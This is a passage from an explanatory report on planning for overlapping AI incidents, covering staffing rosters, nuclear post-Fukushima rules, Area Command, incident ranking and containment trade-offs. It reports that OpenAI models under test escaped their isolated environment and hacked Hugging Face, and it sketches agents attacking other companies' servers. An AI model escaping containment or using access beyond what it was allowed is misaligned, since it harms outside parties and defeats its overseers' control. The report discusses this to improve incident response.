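At a β of 10%, the suppliers share 1.2 outages a year, which account for 7.2 of the 7.7 hours. Even a β of 1% more than doubles the time without either supplier. This is why Rausand and Lundteigen warn in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that common causes can defeat redundancy.

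These values of β are invented. A company could estimate its own by counting how many of one supplier's outages also hit the other, but with about one shared outage a year, a decent estimate would take several years. Until then, looking for shared cloud regions and login services is probably more informative than counting.

The model is also crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* notes that it allows for only two outcomes, a single failure or the failure of the whole group. With three suppliers, it would count every shared outage as hitting all three. The alpha model has a separate probability for each number of failures, but needs more data.

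Both models are designed for similar parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a common-cause group as components that are usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two AI model suppliers fit that description. Because a misuse campaign and an outage don't, it is more natural to treat their shared cause as an event with its own rate, like the faulty update above.

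### From overlap to a roster

The number of people needed is roles times shifts times incidents. With the four roles in the Coalition for Secure AI's sample matrix (incident commander, AI engineer, legal and communications) and three eight-hour shifts, one incident takes 12 people, two take 24, and three take 36.

This assumes one person per role per shift and no days off, which is tolerable for a few days. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The 14-day compromise would need about 17 people for the four roles. A company can reduce that number by deciding that some roles, perhaps the lawyer, don't need night cover.

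Few companies will have 24 trained responders, but the calculation also gives a list of posts to fill, and writing a name against each one shows where the plan depends on the same person twice. For the invented company, the day shift might look like this:

| Role | Misbehaviour playbook | Compromise playbook | Outage playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Priya | Tomas | Priya |
| AI engineer | Marek | Marek | Marek |
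| Legal | Ines | Ines | Ines |
| Communications | Joe | Joe | Joe |

The three playbooks have 12 posts, filled by only five people. Each playbook looks fully staffed on its own, but Priya can't command a misbehaviour incident and an outage at the same time, and Marek, the only engineer, is double-booked in every pairing of incidents. Training a second engineer would ease all three pairings, while adding a third commander would ease only one.

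The search should also cover deputies, since Priya's stand-in may well be Tomas. It should include anyone whose approval a containment step requires, anyone who is the only holder of a system's credentials, and any outside firm on retainer. Two simultaneous misuse campaigns are the most likely overlap, so the planner should also compare the misuse playbook with itself and count everyone named in it as needed twice.

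It is less clear whether Ines and Joe could each cover two incidents. A lawyer or press officer might be able to, particularly if both incidents need the same announcement. After an accident involved several reactors at once, the nuclear industry had to decide which roles could be shared.

### What nuclear regulators changed after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to all six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed disabled the emergency generators for four of them. Explosions damaged three reactor buildings. Operators had to deal with several reactors and their pools of spent fuel at the same time, with few working instruments.

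An NRC task force reviewed American plants that July. Of the 65 sites, 36 had two or three reactors, but emergency drills did not include accidents at more than one reactor. The operators had neither designed nor drilled their on-site technical and repair centres for such an accident. The task force warned that having one person manage the technical response for several reactors could lead to errors. The NRC's specialists also had to improvise while following the Japanese accident, because their software could not combine radiation releases from several sources. The task force recommended that emergency plans cover both multi-reactor accidents and long power cuts.

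On 12 March 2012 the NRC sent every plant operator a letter, *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* (2012), asking them to work out the staff they would need if a natural disaster affected every reactor on the site, cut all alternating-current power for a long time and made the site hard to reach. Operators also had to check for collateral duties, meaning extra tasks that would stop people from doing their assigned emergency job on time, which is like checking whether the same person is named for more than one role.

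The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade group, responded with its *Guideline for Assessing Beyond Design Basis Accident Response Staffing and Communications Capabilities* (2012). "Beyond design basis" means more severe than the plant's designers had planned for. The guideline assumes that only the smallest permitted shift is on site, as on a night or holiday, that nobody else can reach the site for the first six hours, and that access stays limited until hour 24.

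The Nuclear Energy Institute then divided the roles into three groups:

| Rule | Roles |
|---|---|
| One person per reactor, with no other function | Coordinators for the reactor's overall response, operations, maintenance, engineering and repair teams |
| A separate team per reactor, whose members may do other jobs for that reactor | Engineering assessment, choice of strategies for a severe accident |
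| No extra staff for additional reactors | Senior command, off-site radiation estimates, contact with the regulator, public information, logistics |

Repair work needs two mechanics, two electricians and two instrument technicians for each reactor. The guideline's formula for radiation technicians adds together two per reactor for repair teams, the number needed for emergency cooling and similar work, and the number already occupied by other emergency duties. Leaving out this last group would count the same people twice.

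Under these rules, each incident on the AI roster would have its own commander and engineer, but legal and communications staff would cover both incidents. Two incidents would then need 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 people in dedicated roles and 2 × 3 = 6 in shared ones, or 18 instead of 24. An engineer could take on a second task within the same incident, but not in the other one.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's division of roles doesn't transfer exactly to AI. Reactors on one site usually have the same owner, regulator and neighbours, so one public statement can cover them all. A misuse campaign and an unrelated data breach may involve different laws and different customers, which might be too much for one lawyer to handle. The Institute also based its division on a review of the Fukushima timeline rather than trials of teams of different sizes. Still, sharing outward-facing roles and separating diagnosis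 and repair roles seems a reasonable starting point for AI.

### If the rates are guesses

An obvious objection is that a company has no reliable values for λ and d, so the 11 days are false precision. The objection is right about the 11 days. When ρ is small, the time with two or more incidents open is roughly proportional to ρ², and the time with three or more to ρ³. Overestimating every rate by a factor of two therefore makes the estimate for two incidents almost four times too high. The table scales the invented company's whole load up and down:

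| Load compared with the example | ρ | Days a year with two or more open | Days a year with three or more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Half | 0.13 | 3 | 0.1 |
| As in the example | 0.27 | 11 | 1 |
| Double | 0.54 | 37 | 6 |
| Four times | 1.07 | 106 | 34 |

Even at a quarter of the example load, the company has two incidents open at once for most of a day each year, so planning for two makes sense across the whole range. Three incidents rarely overlap by chance until the load is about double the example. Below that, a yearly common cause like the faulty update would produce far more triple overlap than coincidence does, so a company with a load like this one should prepare for three mainly by looking for shared dependencies. At four times the load, incidents overlap routinely, and the company needs permanent staff instead of an emergency roster.

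Rare, long incidents are the hardest to estimate. A company that has gone a year without a compromise can't rule out a true rate as high as three a year, because at that rate it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. In the example, a rate of zero gives 8 days of overlap and a rate of three gives 17, but the decision to plan for two incidents is the same either way.

Uneven timing is another source of error. If all 43 incidents fell in half the year, perhaps around model launches, the total overlap would rise from 11 days to about 19. A company that can predict its busy periods can schedule extra cover for them and save money during the rest of the year.

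Some names appear in more than one column regardless of how often incidents happen. Marek, for example, is in three. Similarly, the nuclear industry's staffing guidance doesn't require operators to estimate the chance of a multi-reactor accident, because they assume that one has happened and count the people.

### When planning for overlap isn't worth the cost

Rates matter for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a second on-call team costs $600,000 a year. With 11 days of overlap a year, it pays for itself if it prevents about $55,000 of harm per day of overlap, which is plausible for a large company. A small deployer with two 2-day incidents and six quarter-day outages a year would, by chance, have two of them open at once for about an hour a year. The team would have to prevent harm at a rate of nearly $15 million a day to pay for itself, so that company should spend the money elsewhere.

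Its incidents could still share a cause. A bad model update that started two one-day incidents together once every two years would give it half a day of overlap a year, about 12 times as much as expected by chance. But a tested fallback would be a cheaper solution than a second team.

Checking the roster for names that appear twice takes much less work than keeping staff on standby, though perhaps more than it first appears. The NRC estimated in its letter that the staffing question would take 50 hours of work per plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute expected a multi-reactor analysis to take three months to complete and validate. A deployer with three playbooks and a dozen responders should be able to do a useful version of the check in an afternoon.

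The NRC later decided not to make some of this planning compulsory. In 2015 it proposed a rule that included staffing analysis for multi-reactor events. The final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), dropped the proposed requirements on staffing, communications, drills and command, and left all but command to guidance. It kept the core duty to have strategies for cooling the fuel after a loss of all alternating-current power. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reported that the vote was split and that Commissioner Baran had drawn attention to the dropped requirements.

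The commission judged that requiring software to estimate radiation from several sources at once would not substantially increase safety, because accidents with several sources were rare and made up a very small part of a plant's total risk. Operating plants had also already installed the software and committed to maintaining it, so a rule would have added little. The rarity argument is weaker for a company whose incidents overlap every month or so.

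## Deciding whether incidents are connected and who directs the response

A roster calculation requires the number of incidents, which responders rarely know at the outset. They must decide whether alerts, complaints and odd behaviour belong to one incident or several before they know how many commanders to call.

*Area Command* (Great Circle Associates, June 2026) sets out three options. Its author, Brent Chapman, built the incident management programme at Slack, the workplace messaging company, and now runs Great Circle, a consultancy. According to his speaker profile for DevOpsDays Rockies (2026), a software conference, he also created Google's incident protocol.

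| Option | When it fits | What a wrong choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the incidents separate | They have different causes and rarely get in each other's way | Teams repeat each other's work or undo each other's fixes |
| Merge them | Responders have found a shared cause | The team fixes one fault and overlooks the other |
| Keep them separate under a coordinator | They have different causes but need the same scarce people or systems | A senior person spends time on coordination that nobody needed |

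The drawbacks in the table are partly inferred, but Chapman says explicitly that incidents should be handled separately by default. Slack, with a few thousand engineers, often had half a dozen incidents open on an ordinary weekday. Each had its own commander, responders and chat channel, and most proceeded without anyone thinking about the others.

### What each mistake costs

Google's *Incident Response* describes a case in which responders wrongly linked two problems. In May 2017 a developer noticed that a new version of the Google Home speaker software was fetching voice-recognition files about every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. A colleague then linked the problem to a known bug, and the team raised the server's traffic limit and restarted the release. The known bug caused some of the extra traffic but was not the main cause.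 When the release reached every device, on a weekend in June, users lost half their requests. Google puts much of the blame on the team's failure to declare an incident early, but the false link also gave the team a reason to resume a release it had rightly stopped.

A merger is also hard to reverse. Chapman compares splitting a merged incident to reopening a closed one, and advises opening a new incident instead.

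Teams waste effort when they fail to merge connected incidents. In October 2017, faulty time servers at PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting engineers, set off alerts for three teams, at 7:53, 8:20 and 9:17 p.m. The engineers found each other informally, but nobody declared a major incident until 9:49. The repair then took more than eight hours, so an earlier declaration might not have helped much.

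Missing a connection can do more harm when the incidents are in different companies. In July 2026, models that the lab OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI writes that its agents had also caused an internal outage early that month. Stimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was behind the hack. In the meantime, each company investigated its own part of the same event.

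Keeping incidents separate is still the better default, because joining them later is much easier than splitting them. As a low-effort safeguard, one person can follow both. If responders do merge two incidents, they could keep a small team on each original set of symptoms so that the merger can be reversed. Chapman recommends such teams, which he calls workstreams, once an incident has more than about eight to ten active responders, but using them for this purpose extends his advice.

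### Evidence that two incidents are connected

Overlap in time is, by itself, weak evidence that incidents are connected. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so a link is possible, but nobody had publicly confirmed one.

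A company can use its own incident rates to estimate how strongly overlapping timing suggests that incidents are connected. The hypothetical company with 43 incidents a year would have about 10 that start by chance while another is open. Suppose that once a year, a faulty update also causes three related incidents. The second and third start while another is open, so 2 of the 12 overlapping starts, or about 17%, are connected.

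Incidents starting within the same hour are much stronger evidence of a connection. By chance, this company would see an incident start within an hour of another only about once in five years (43 × 43 ÷ 8,760 hours gives 0.21 a year). If the update's three incidents start within the same hour, they add two connected starts a year, and the probability of a connection is about 90%. If all incidents come to light during some 2,000 working hours a year, chance pairs are more common and the probability falls to about 68%. A company as large as Slack would see so many chance pairs that even starting within the same hour would be weak evidence of a connection.

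Shared accounts or credentials are usually more specific evidence that incidents are connected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, after its internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the two incidents were the same. A credential that hundreds of systems use would be much weaker evidence.

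Responders can start by looking for shared components and recent changes, but these are weak evidence of a connection because most systems in a company share a component and have changed recently. A better test is to look for another effect of the suspected cause that nobody has checked yet. If a failing login service explains both incidents, for example, other products that use it should be failing too. Chapman gives this kind of cross-checking to an incident tech lead, who runs the technical investigation while the incident commander deals with staffing and executives. Undoing the suspected change is an even stronger test, because both sets of symptoms should stop if that change caused them.

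### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Incidents can share several kinds of evidence and still have separate causes. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults reduced the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which includes Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

| Fault | Started | Effect | Fixed |
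|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Code change that triggered a hidden compiler bug on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Model sometimes lost its most probable next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

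The routing fault, which sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs, is the only one for which Anthropic published the share of requests affected. The worst hour came on 31 August. Two days earlier, engineers had made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers, and it accidentally increased the misrouting. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

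User reports therefore conflicted. Some users saw serious problems and others saw none, and symptoms varied by model, platform and date. Anthropic writes that this "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". It didn't open an investigation until late August because early complaints had resembled the normal variation in user feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

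The delay also had causes other than the overlap. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The routing fault began almost three weeks before the other two, so a better test might have caught it while it was the only fault.

The two TPU faults show the risk of merging incidents too early. They started within about a day of each other, on the same type of chip, and both disrupted the step in which the model picks its next word. If responders had treated them as one incident, they could easily have declared it over after correcting the faulty setting on 2 September. But the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 until 4 September, and Anthropic didn't undo the change on Opus 3 until 12 September.

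The compiler bug had been there for months, but a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. A list of recent changes therefore needs to include removed safeguards.

Anthropic reported the quality problems as a single public incident, *Model output quality* (2025), which it closed on 17 September. A single notice makes sense even when engineers need three investigations, because customers mainly want to know whether they can trust the answers.

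Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces what again looked like one general decline to three separate changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The 26 March change contained a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. Some users complained that Claude was forgetful, and others that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. These looked like separate faults, but Anthropic believes that the bug caused both. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

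Sorting complaints by model, platform and date before counting them would probably help in cases like these. In 2025, for example, the two TPU faults did not affect Claude on other companies' clouds, so a complaint from a customer using Claude there must have had another cause.

### What to do before anyone knows the cause

Responders can often limit harm before they know the cause. Google calls such steps generic mitigations, and its examples include undoing a recent release and sending traffic away from a failing region. In one outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google estimates that the outage would have ended by 10 a.m. instead of after noon if engineers had undone recent changes to the software images as soon as they knew roughly where the fault was.

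Google also calls these steps "blunt instruments" that can disrupt other things. During the Google Home incident, engineers moved traffic off one struggling cluster, and errors rose in the clusters that received it. This side effect was useful because it suggested that the traffic limit was the problem.

When several explanations are possible, responders can list them, identify the steps that would be right under all of them, and hold off on any that would be right under only one. Suppose a lab's monitoring system shows agents in 40 customer accounts trying to break into other companies' servers. A model released the day before may be misbehaving, customers may be misusing it, or an intruder may have taken over the accounts.

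| Step | If misbehaviour | If misuse | If compromise | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs, prompts and model settings | Helps reproduce the fault | Shows what users asked for | Shows what the intruder did | Now |
| Cut these agents off from outside networks | Stops the attacks | Stops the attacks | Stops the attacks | Now |
| Suspend the 40 accounts' access keys | Stops the agents from restarting | Stops the abuse | Locks out the intruder | Now |
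| Return to the previous model | Probably fixes it | Helps little | Could load a version that the intruder has altered | After checking the stored copy |
| Ban the 40 customers | Punishes the innocent | Justified | Punishes the victims | After reading the prompts |
| Replace every access key at the lab | Disrupts service for nothing | Disrupts service for nothing | Necessary if the intruder has gone further | After signs of wider access |

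Three people could then try to tell the explanations apart. One would read the prompts to see whether customers had asked for attacks. Another would check the accounts for logins from unfamiliar places, and a third would run the same prompts on the previous model in an isolated environment. If ordinary requests produce attacks with the new model but not the previous one, misbehaviour is the likely cause.

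The three explanations can also be true together. An intruder could take over customers' accounts and use them to misuse a model that works normally. At OpenAI, misbehaving models were themselves the intruder. The three immediate steps are still right in both cases, which is a big advantage. But suspending the accounts interrupts customers who have done nothing wrong, and may alert an intruder who has other, undiscovered accounts.

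It would sometimes be a mistake to delay a step because only one explanation supports it. Suppose replacing all the keys would cost $500,000 in disruption, and leaving a real intruder inside for another hour would cost $5 million. Replacing the keys at once is worthwhile if the probability of wider access is above 10%. These figures are invented, and a real team would have to guess its own under pressure, but even rough guesses would show which delays are dangerous.

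The best approach is to open one incident for the burst of activity, with one commander who calls in people from all three playbooks. If the activity turns out to have two unrelated causes, the commander can open a new incident for one of them.

### How Area Command works

Incidents with different causes can still compete for the same people or systems. Emergency services deal with this through Area Command, part of the Incident Command System, which firefighters created in 1968 for wildfires. California's fire services use FIRESCOPE's *Managing Large Scale Incidents* (2020) as their manual.

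Emergency services activate an area command when incidents compete for resources. The conditions FIRESCOPE lists are several major incidents close together, greater danger to people or property because incidents compete for limited resources, and difficulty allocating resources between incidents. FEMA's *Area Command*, a training page from the US federal emergency agency, adds that services should activate it only if necessary. At Slack, Chapman activated it when commanders could not settle a conflict themselves. Two commanders nearly always could, but three often had more trouble.

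The head of the agency appoints the Area Commander and grants their authority. FIRESCOPE calls for a standard procedure, written beforehand, that defines this authority and its limits. The Area Commander can rank the incidents and move resources between them, and incident commanders must accept the ranking even if they disagree with it.

The Area Commander doesn't run any of the incidents. The Idaho Office of Emergency Management (2021) gives the post "no operational responsibilities" in its training slides. FIRESCOPE gives the post somewhat more power, including changing an incident's staff if necessary, but tells the Area Commander to leave incident commanders as much flexibility as possible. It also advises against basing Area Command at one of the incidents, because people may confuse the two. Slack's version of Area Command had no tech lead, since all the technical work stayed within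 the incidents.

Each incident commander briefs the Area Commander, ideally in a short joint meeting with a fixed agenda. Executives contact incident teams through the Area Commander. At Slack, Area Command had its own incident number and chat channel, and an incident commander who was too busy to take part could send a liaison, but never the tech lead.

Area Command begins to close down when the incidents stop competing for resources. Slack used it about twice a year, usually for about an hour, and often closed it well before the incidents were over.

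Chapman describes three hypothetical incidents whose fixes all need the same deployment pipeline, the system that puts new code into service. In incident A, customers are getting errors. In B, a link to a partner is down. C is rated less severe, but its growing backlog of data will cause worse failures than A or B within hours. The pipeline can safely handle only one risky fix at a time, and at Slack such a fix could take a couple of hours.

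A hypothetical example shows why the order of fixes matters. Suppose incidents A, B and C each take two hours to fix. A causes 3 units of harm an hour, and B causes 2. C causes none for the first three hours, then 10 an hour.

| Order of fixes | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (current severity) | 6 | 8 | 30 | 44 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

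Fixing the least severe incident first almost halves the harm. Commander C knows how fast the backlog is growing, but not how much harm the delay would add to A or B, so someone has to collect all three estimates.

### Ranking a safety incident against an outage

Chapman mentions two common rules for prioritizing incidents: higher severity comes first, and incidents that affect customers come before internal ones. The second rule would be dangerous at a lab. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so customers would have noticed nothing at first. If the lab's paid service had gone down at the same time, following the rule would have meant sending engineers to the outage instead.

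Incidents should be ranked first by the harm expected over the next few hours, including harm to people outside the company, then by whether staff could lose the ability to monitor or stop a model, and last by lost revenue. This means safety incidents should not always come first. For example, an outage at a hospital that relies on the model matters more than a chatbot that occasionally breaks a minor content rule.

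The chief executive and board could approve that ranking before any incident, and a named Area Commander would apply it during one. The Area Commander should know both safety and operations well, but should not report to the head of sales or of the product that is down. Under FIRESCOPE's checklist, the Area Commander resolves conflicts between what is happening at incidents and executives' "wants", which is hard to do if one of those executives sets the commander's bonus.

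Commercial pressure can still affect the decision, but a few rules would make that less likely. A lab could let the head of safety pause a model alone but require a second signature to restart it. It could also require an executive who overrules the Area Commander to write down the reason and send it to a board member the same day. These rules adapt the fire services' written authority and decision logs, and there is no evidence yet of how well they would work at a lab.

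Automatic rules are another protection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. This should be especially useful during concurrent incidents, because the activity pauses even if an outage is keeping everyone busy, and no tired manager has to choose safety over customers. But false alarms also cause pauses when nobody is free to dismiss them, so managers will be tempted to loosen the rule.

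Labs have recently accepted some commercial cost for safety. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But these pauses came after serious incidents had become public, and pausing training has a smaller immediate cost than switching off a service that customers pay for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits on its pace instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Similarly, outsiders can check a lab's ranking more easily if the lab wrote it down in advance than if it made it up during an incident.

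### The case against another layer of command

Area Command takes a lot of resources for something so rarely needed. Slack used it for about two hours a year, despite having thousands of engineers and frequent overlapping incidents. A smaller company might go years without using it, and its staff would forget how it works.

Setting it up for an unexpected event also "requires a significant period of time", according to FIRESCOPE, although plans and exercises shorten this. If two commanders could settle a conflict in ten minutes, calling in a third person would only slow them down. Someone must also be free to take the role. The invented company's roster had only two commanders, Priya and Tomas, and both would be busy if a misbehaving model and a compromise overlapped.

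An Area Commander may also make worse decisions than the people closest to the incidents, because information can get lost before it reaches the commander. And when one person ranks all the incidents, people who want to influence the ranking know whom to pressure.

There is also little evidence in favour. Chapman's account is one practitioner's recollection, and he sells training in this kind of incident management. Neither he nor FIRESCOPE compares similar responses with and without Area Command. Fire services also have conditions that labs lack. Their incidents are in visibly different places, and fire engines can do much the same job at any of them. At a lab, an engineer who knows how a particular model was trained may be of little use in a network outage.

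Sometimes it would be better to remove the bottleneck. If incidents keep competing for one deployment pipeline, adding a second might take less effort than repeatedly negotiating over the first, and training another engineer would help on ordinary days too.

Most of these objections apply to a large or permanent structure. FIRESCOPE's dozen possible posts would be far too many for most AI companies, but a lab can get most of the benefit from one trained person, a deputy and a page setting out their authority. The lab could call that person when two commanders have disagreed for 15 minutes over who gets an engineer or system, or when containing one incident would interfere with another. A small deployer probably needs only the written ranking and the name of whoever applies it. That person will often be the founder, who also worries most about losing customers, so the company should agree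 on the ranking before an incident.

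## Choosing fallbacks and containment steps that do not worsen another failure

After responders rank their open incidents, they have to contain the first one without making the others worse. Suppose a lab withdraws a misbehaving model while a rival's service is down. The lab has contained its own incident, but customers who had just switched from the rival now have nothing to use.

### The main containment steps

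*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early toolkit for labs that discover a danger after releasing a model. It has five groups of measures, which labs can combine: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features or capabilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one hypothetical case, a lab brings back an hourly prompt limit for everyone except an allowlist of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it.

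The toolkit covers only models that customers reach through an interface the lab or a partner controls, since a lab can't recall a model that people have downloaded. It focuses more on dangerous models and users than on intruders, so none of its five groups includes replacing stolen credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI added that step two years later, along with isolating systems, and advised companies to "standardize fallback modes".

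Together with the fallbacks that both documents recommend, the main steps are:

- roll back to an earlier model, or withdraw the model altogether
- restrict users, request rates or the tools that agents can use
- replace credentials
- isolate systems from the network
- switch to another provider or model
- return to manual work

Labs rely mostly on the first four. Deployers have weaker versions of those four and depend more on the last two. For example, a deployer can return to an older model only while the lab still serves it.

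### The conflict matrix

The entries below are inferences from how each step works, not measurements.

| Step | Model misbehaviour | Misuse | Infrastructure compromise | Provider outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the model | Helps if the fault is new | May bring back weaker safeguards | Harmful if the intruder altered the stored copy | Helps only if the new version caused the outage |
| Withdraw the model | Stops the harm | Stops the harm | Closes one way in but leaves the intruder inside | Makes it worse |
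| Restrict users, rates or tools | Limits the damage | Usually the best step | Helps if the intruder is using customers' accounts | Lower request rates ease an overload |
| Replace credentials | Little help | Helps if abusers hold stolen keys | Essential | Harmful if the login service is down, as staff may lock themselves out |
| Isolate systems | Stops agents from reaching outsiders | Little help | Essential | Can cut off monitoring and backup capacity |
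| Switch provider or model | Helps, but the new model has faults of its own | New model may have weaker safeguards | Helps if the intruder is at the old provider | Helps if the new provider is independent |
| Return to manual work | Helps | Helps, since people see each request | Helps if staff have clean records | Helps until the backlog grows too large |

When two incidents are open, a responder reads along a row to find any step that helps one and harms the other. For example, replacing every credential is essential against an intruder but risky while the login service is failing. A team with both problems could disable only the keys it knows are stolen and replace the rest when logins work again.

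Restricting users, rates or tools is not listed as worsening any other failure, so it is a good first move when responders don't yet know what else is failing. Manual work is not listed as harmful either, but few companies can keep it up for long.

### Withdrawing a model creates an outage

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model after a year of commercial use would cause far more disruption.

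An allowlist reduces the disruption, but it can fail when an intrusion accompanies the misuse. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a lab considers keeping access open for allowlisted customers but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts. It helps safety-critical customers move to simpler systems or human operators, then withdraws the model from everyone. The paper advises labs to agree on such fallbacks beforehand and write them into contracts. It adds that for some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

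Human operators can rarely match the AI's volume. Suppose a hospital's AI handles 1,200 booking requests a day and staff can handle 400 by hand. After two days, 1,600 requests are waiting, some of them urgent. The hospital therefore needs a way to find the most urgent 400 each day without the AI.

### Isolation can cut off monitoring

When responders isolate a server, they often cut the connection that carries its logs. They then can't see whether an intruder is still active, or whether the agents on that server have stopped. If other products send their logs through the same network, the team also can't monitor its other incident. It is better to leave one outgoing path to a log store that the server can't alter, and block everything else.

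Isolating a system also alerts an intruder that someone has noticed them. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes do better to let an attacker continue while they identify the attacker and work out how to keep them out. Waiting would be too risky if the attacker were close to reaching the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can undo their theft.

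### Restoring service can destroy evidence

Restarting the servers, a common response to an outage, clears their working memory, which may hold the only trace of what an agent or intruder was doing. The usual advice to take forensic copies first is hard to follow when every minute offline costs money.

A team with 50 identical servers could restart 49 and disconnect the other for investigators, which saves much of the evidence and reduces capacity by 2%. They should keep a server that the intruder is known to have used, if there is one. If they can't spare a server, they could copy the working memory and the agents' current sessions before restarting all 50, and leave the logs on disk, which normally survive a restart.

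### Rolling back can restore an old vulnerability

An earlier model lacks every fix engineers have made since. If a misuse campaign is under way, attackers may already know how to get around the earlier model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem.

During an outage on 18 November 2025, engineers at the network company Cloudflare moved two internal services to an earlier version of its traffic software (Cloudflare, 2025). This reduced errors but did not eliminate them, because the earlier version had the same fault with milder effects. Before a rollback, engineers should therefore check whether the old version has the current fault and which later fixes it lacks.

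### Why a second provider may fail too

Deployers need fallbacks more often than they used to. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, the measurement company Ookla counted 6 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The count is based on users' complaints rather than providers' records.

Switching to another lab's model, the obvious fallback, would have been little help to many users in the November 2025 outage. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora among the affected services, and reports that Claude had problems too. The fault was at Cloudflare rather than in the models. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites.

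The outage began when Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then put duplicate entries into a file that helps the network recognise bots. The file normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again.

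Cloudflare's outage looked like an attack, and some engineers grew more suspicious when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. They restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and all services by 17:06. Between those times, the successful repair had a side effect, as a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes. Monitoring tools had also slowed the network during the outage because they used so much computing power to record the errors.

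Many customers couldn't switch away from Cloudflare because its portal was unreachable, and some also relied on it for the domain name system, which directs visitors to a site's servers (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who did switch lost Cloudflare's filtering of attacks. Aaron Turner, of the advisory firm IANS Research, said several high-profile sites had bypassed Cloudflare during a window of about eight hours. Attackers could have noticed the change and struck. Turner advised these companies to look for intruders who had stayed after the protection came back. Krebs on Security reports no confirmed break-in, but these companies had accepted a higher risk of compromise to end an outage, perhaps without realising it.

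Cloudflare depends on its own suppliers. VentureBeat reported that a few Cloudflare services failed when Google Cloud's identity service failed in June 2025. OpenAI acknowledged login problems and Anthropic reported more errors from Claude, though neither company blamed Google in its statement.

The shared supplier may also be a computing centre. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' incident records that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes.

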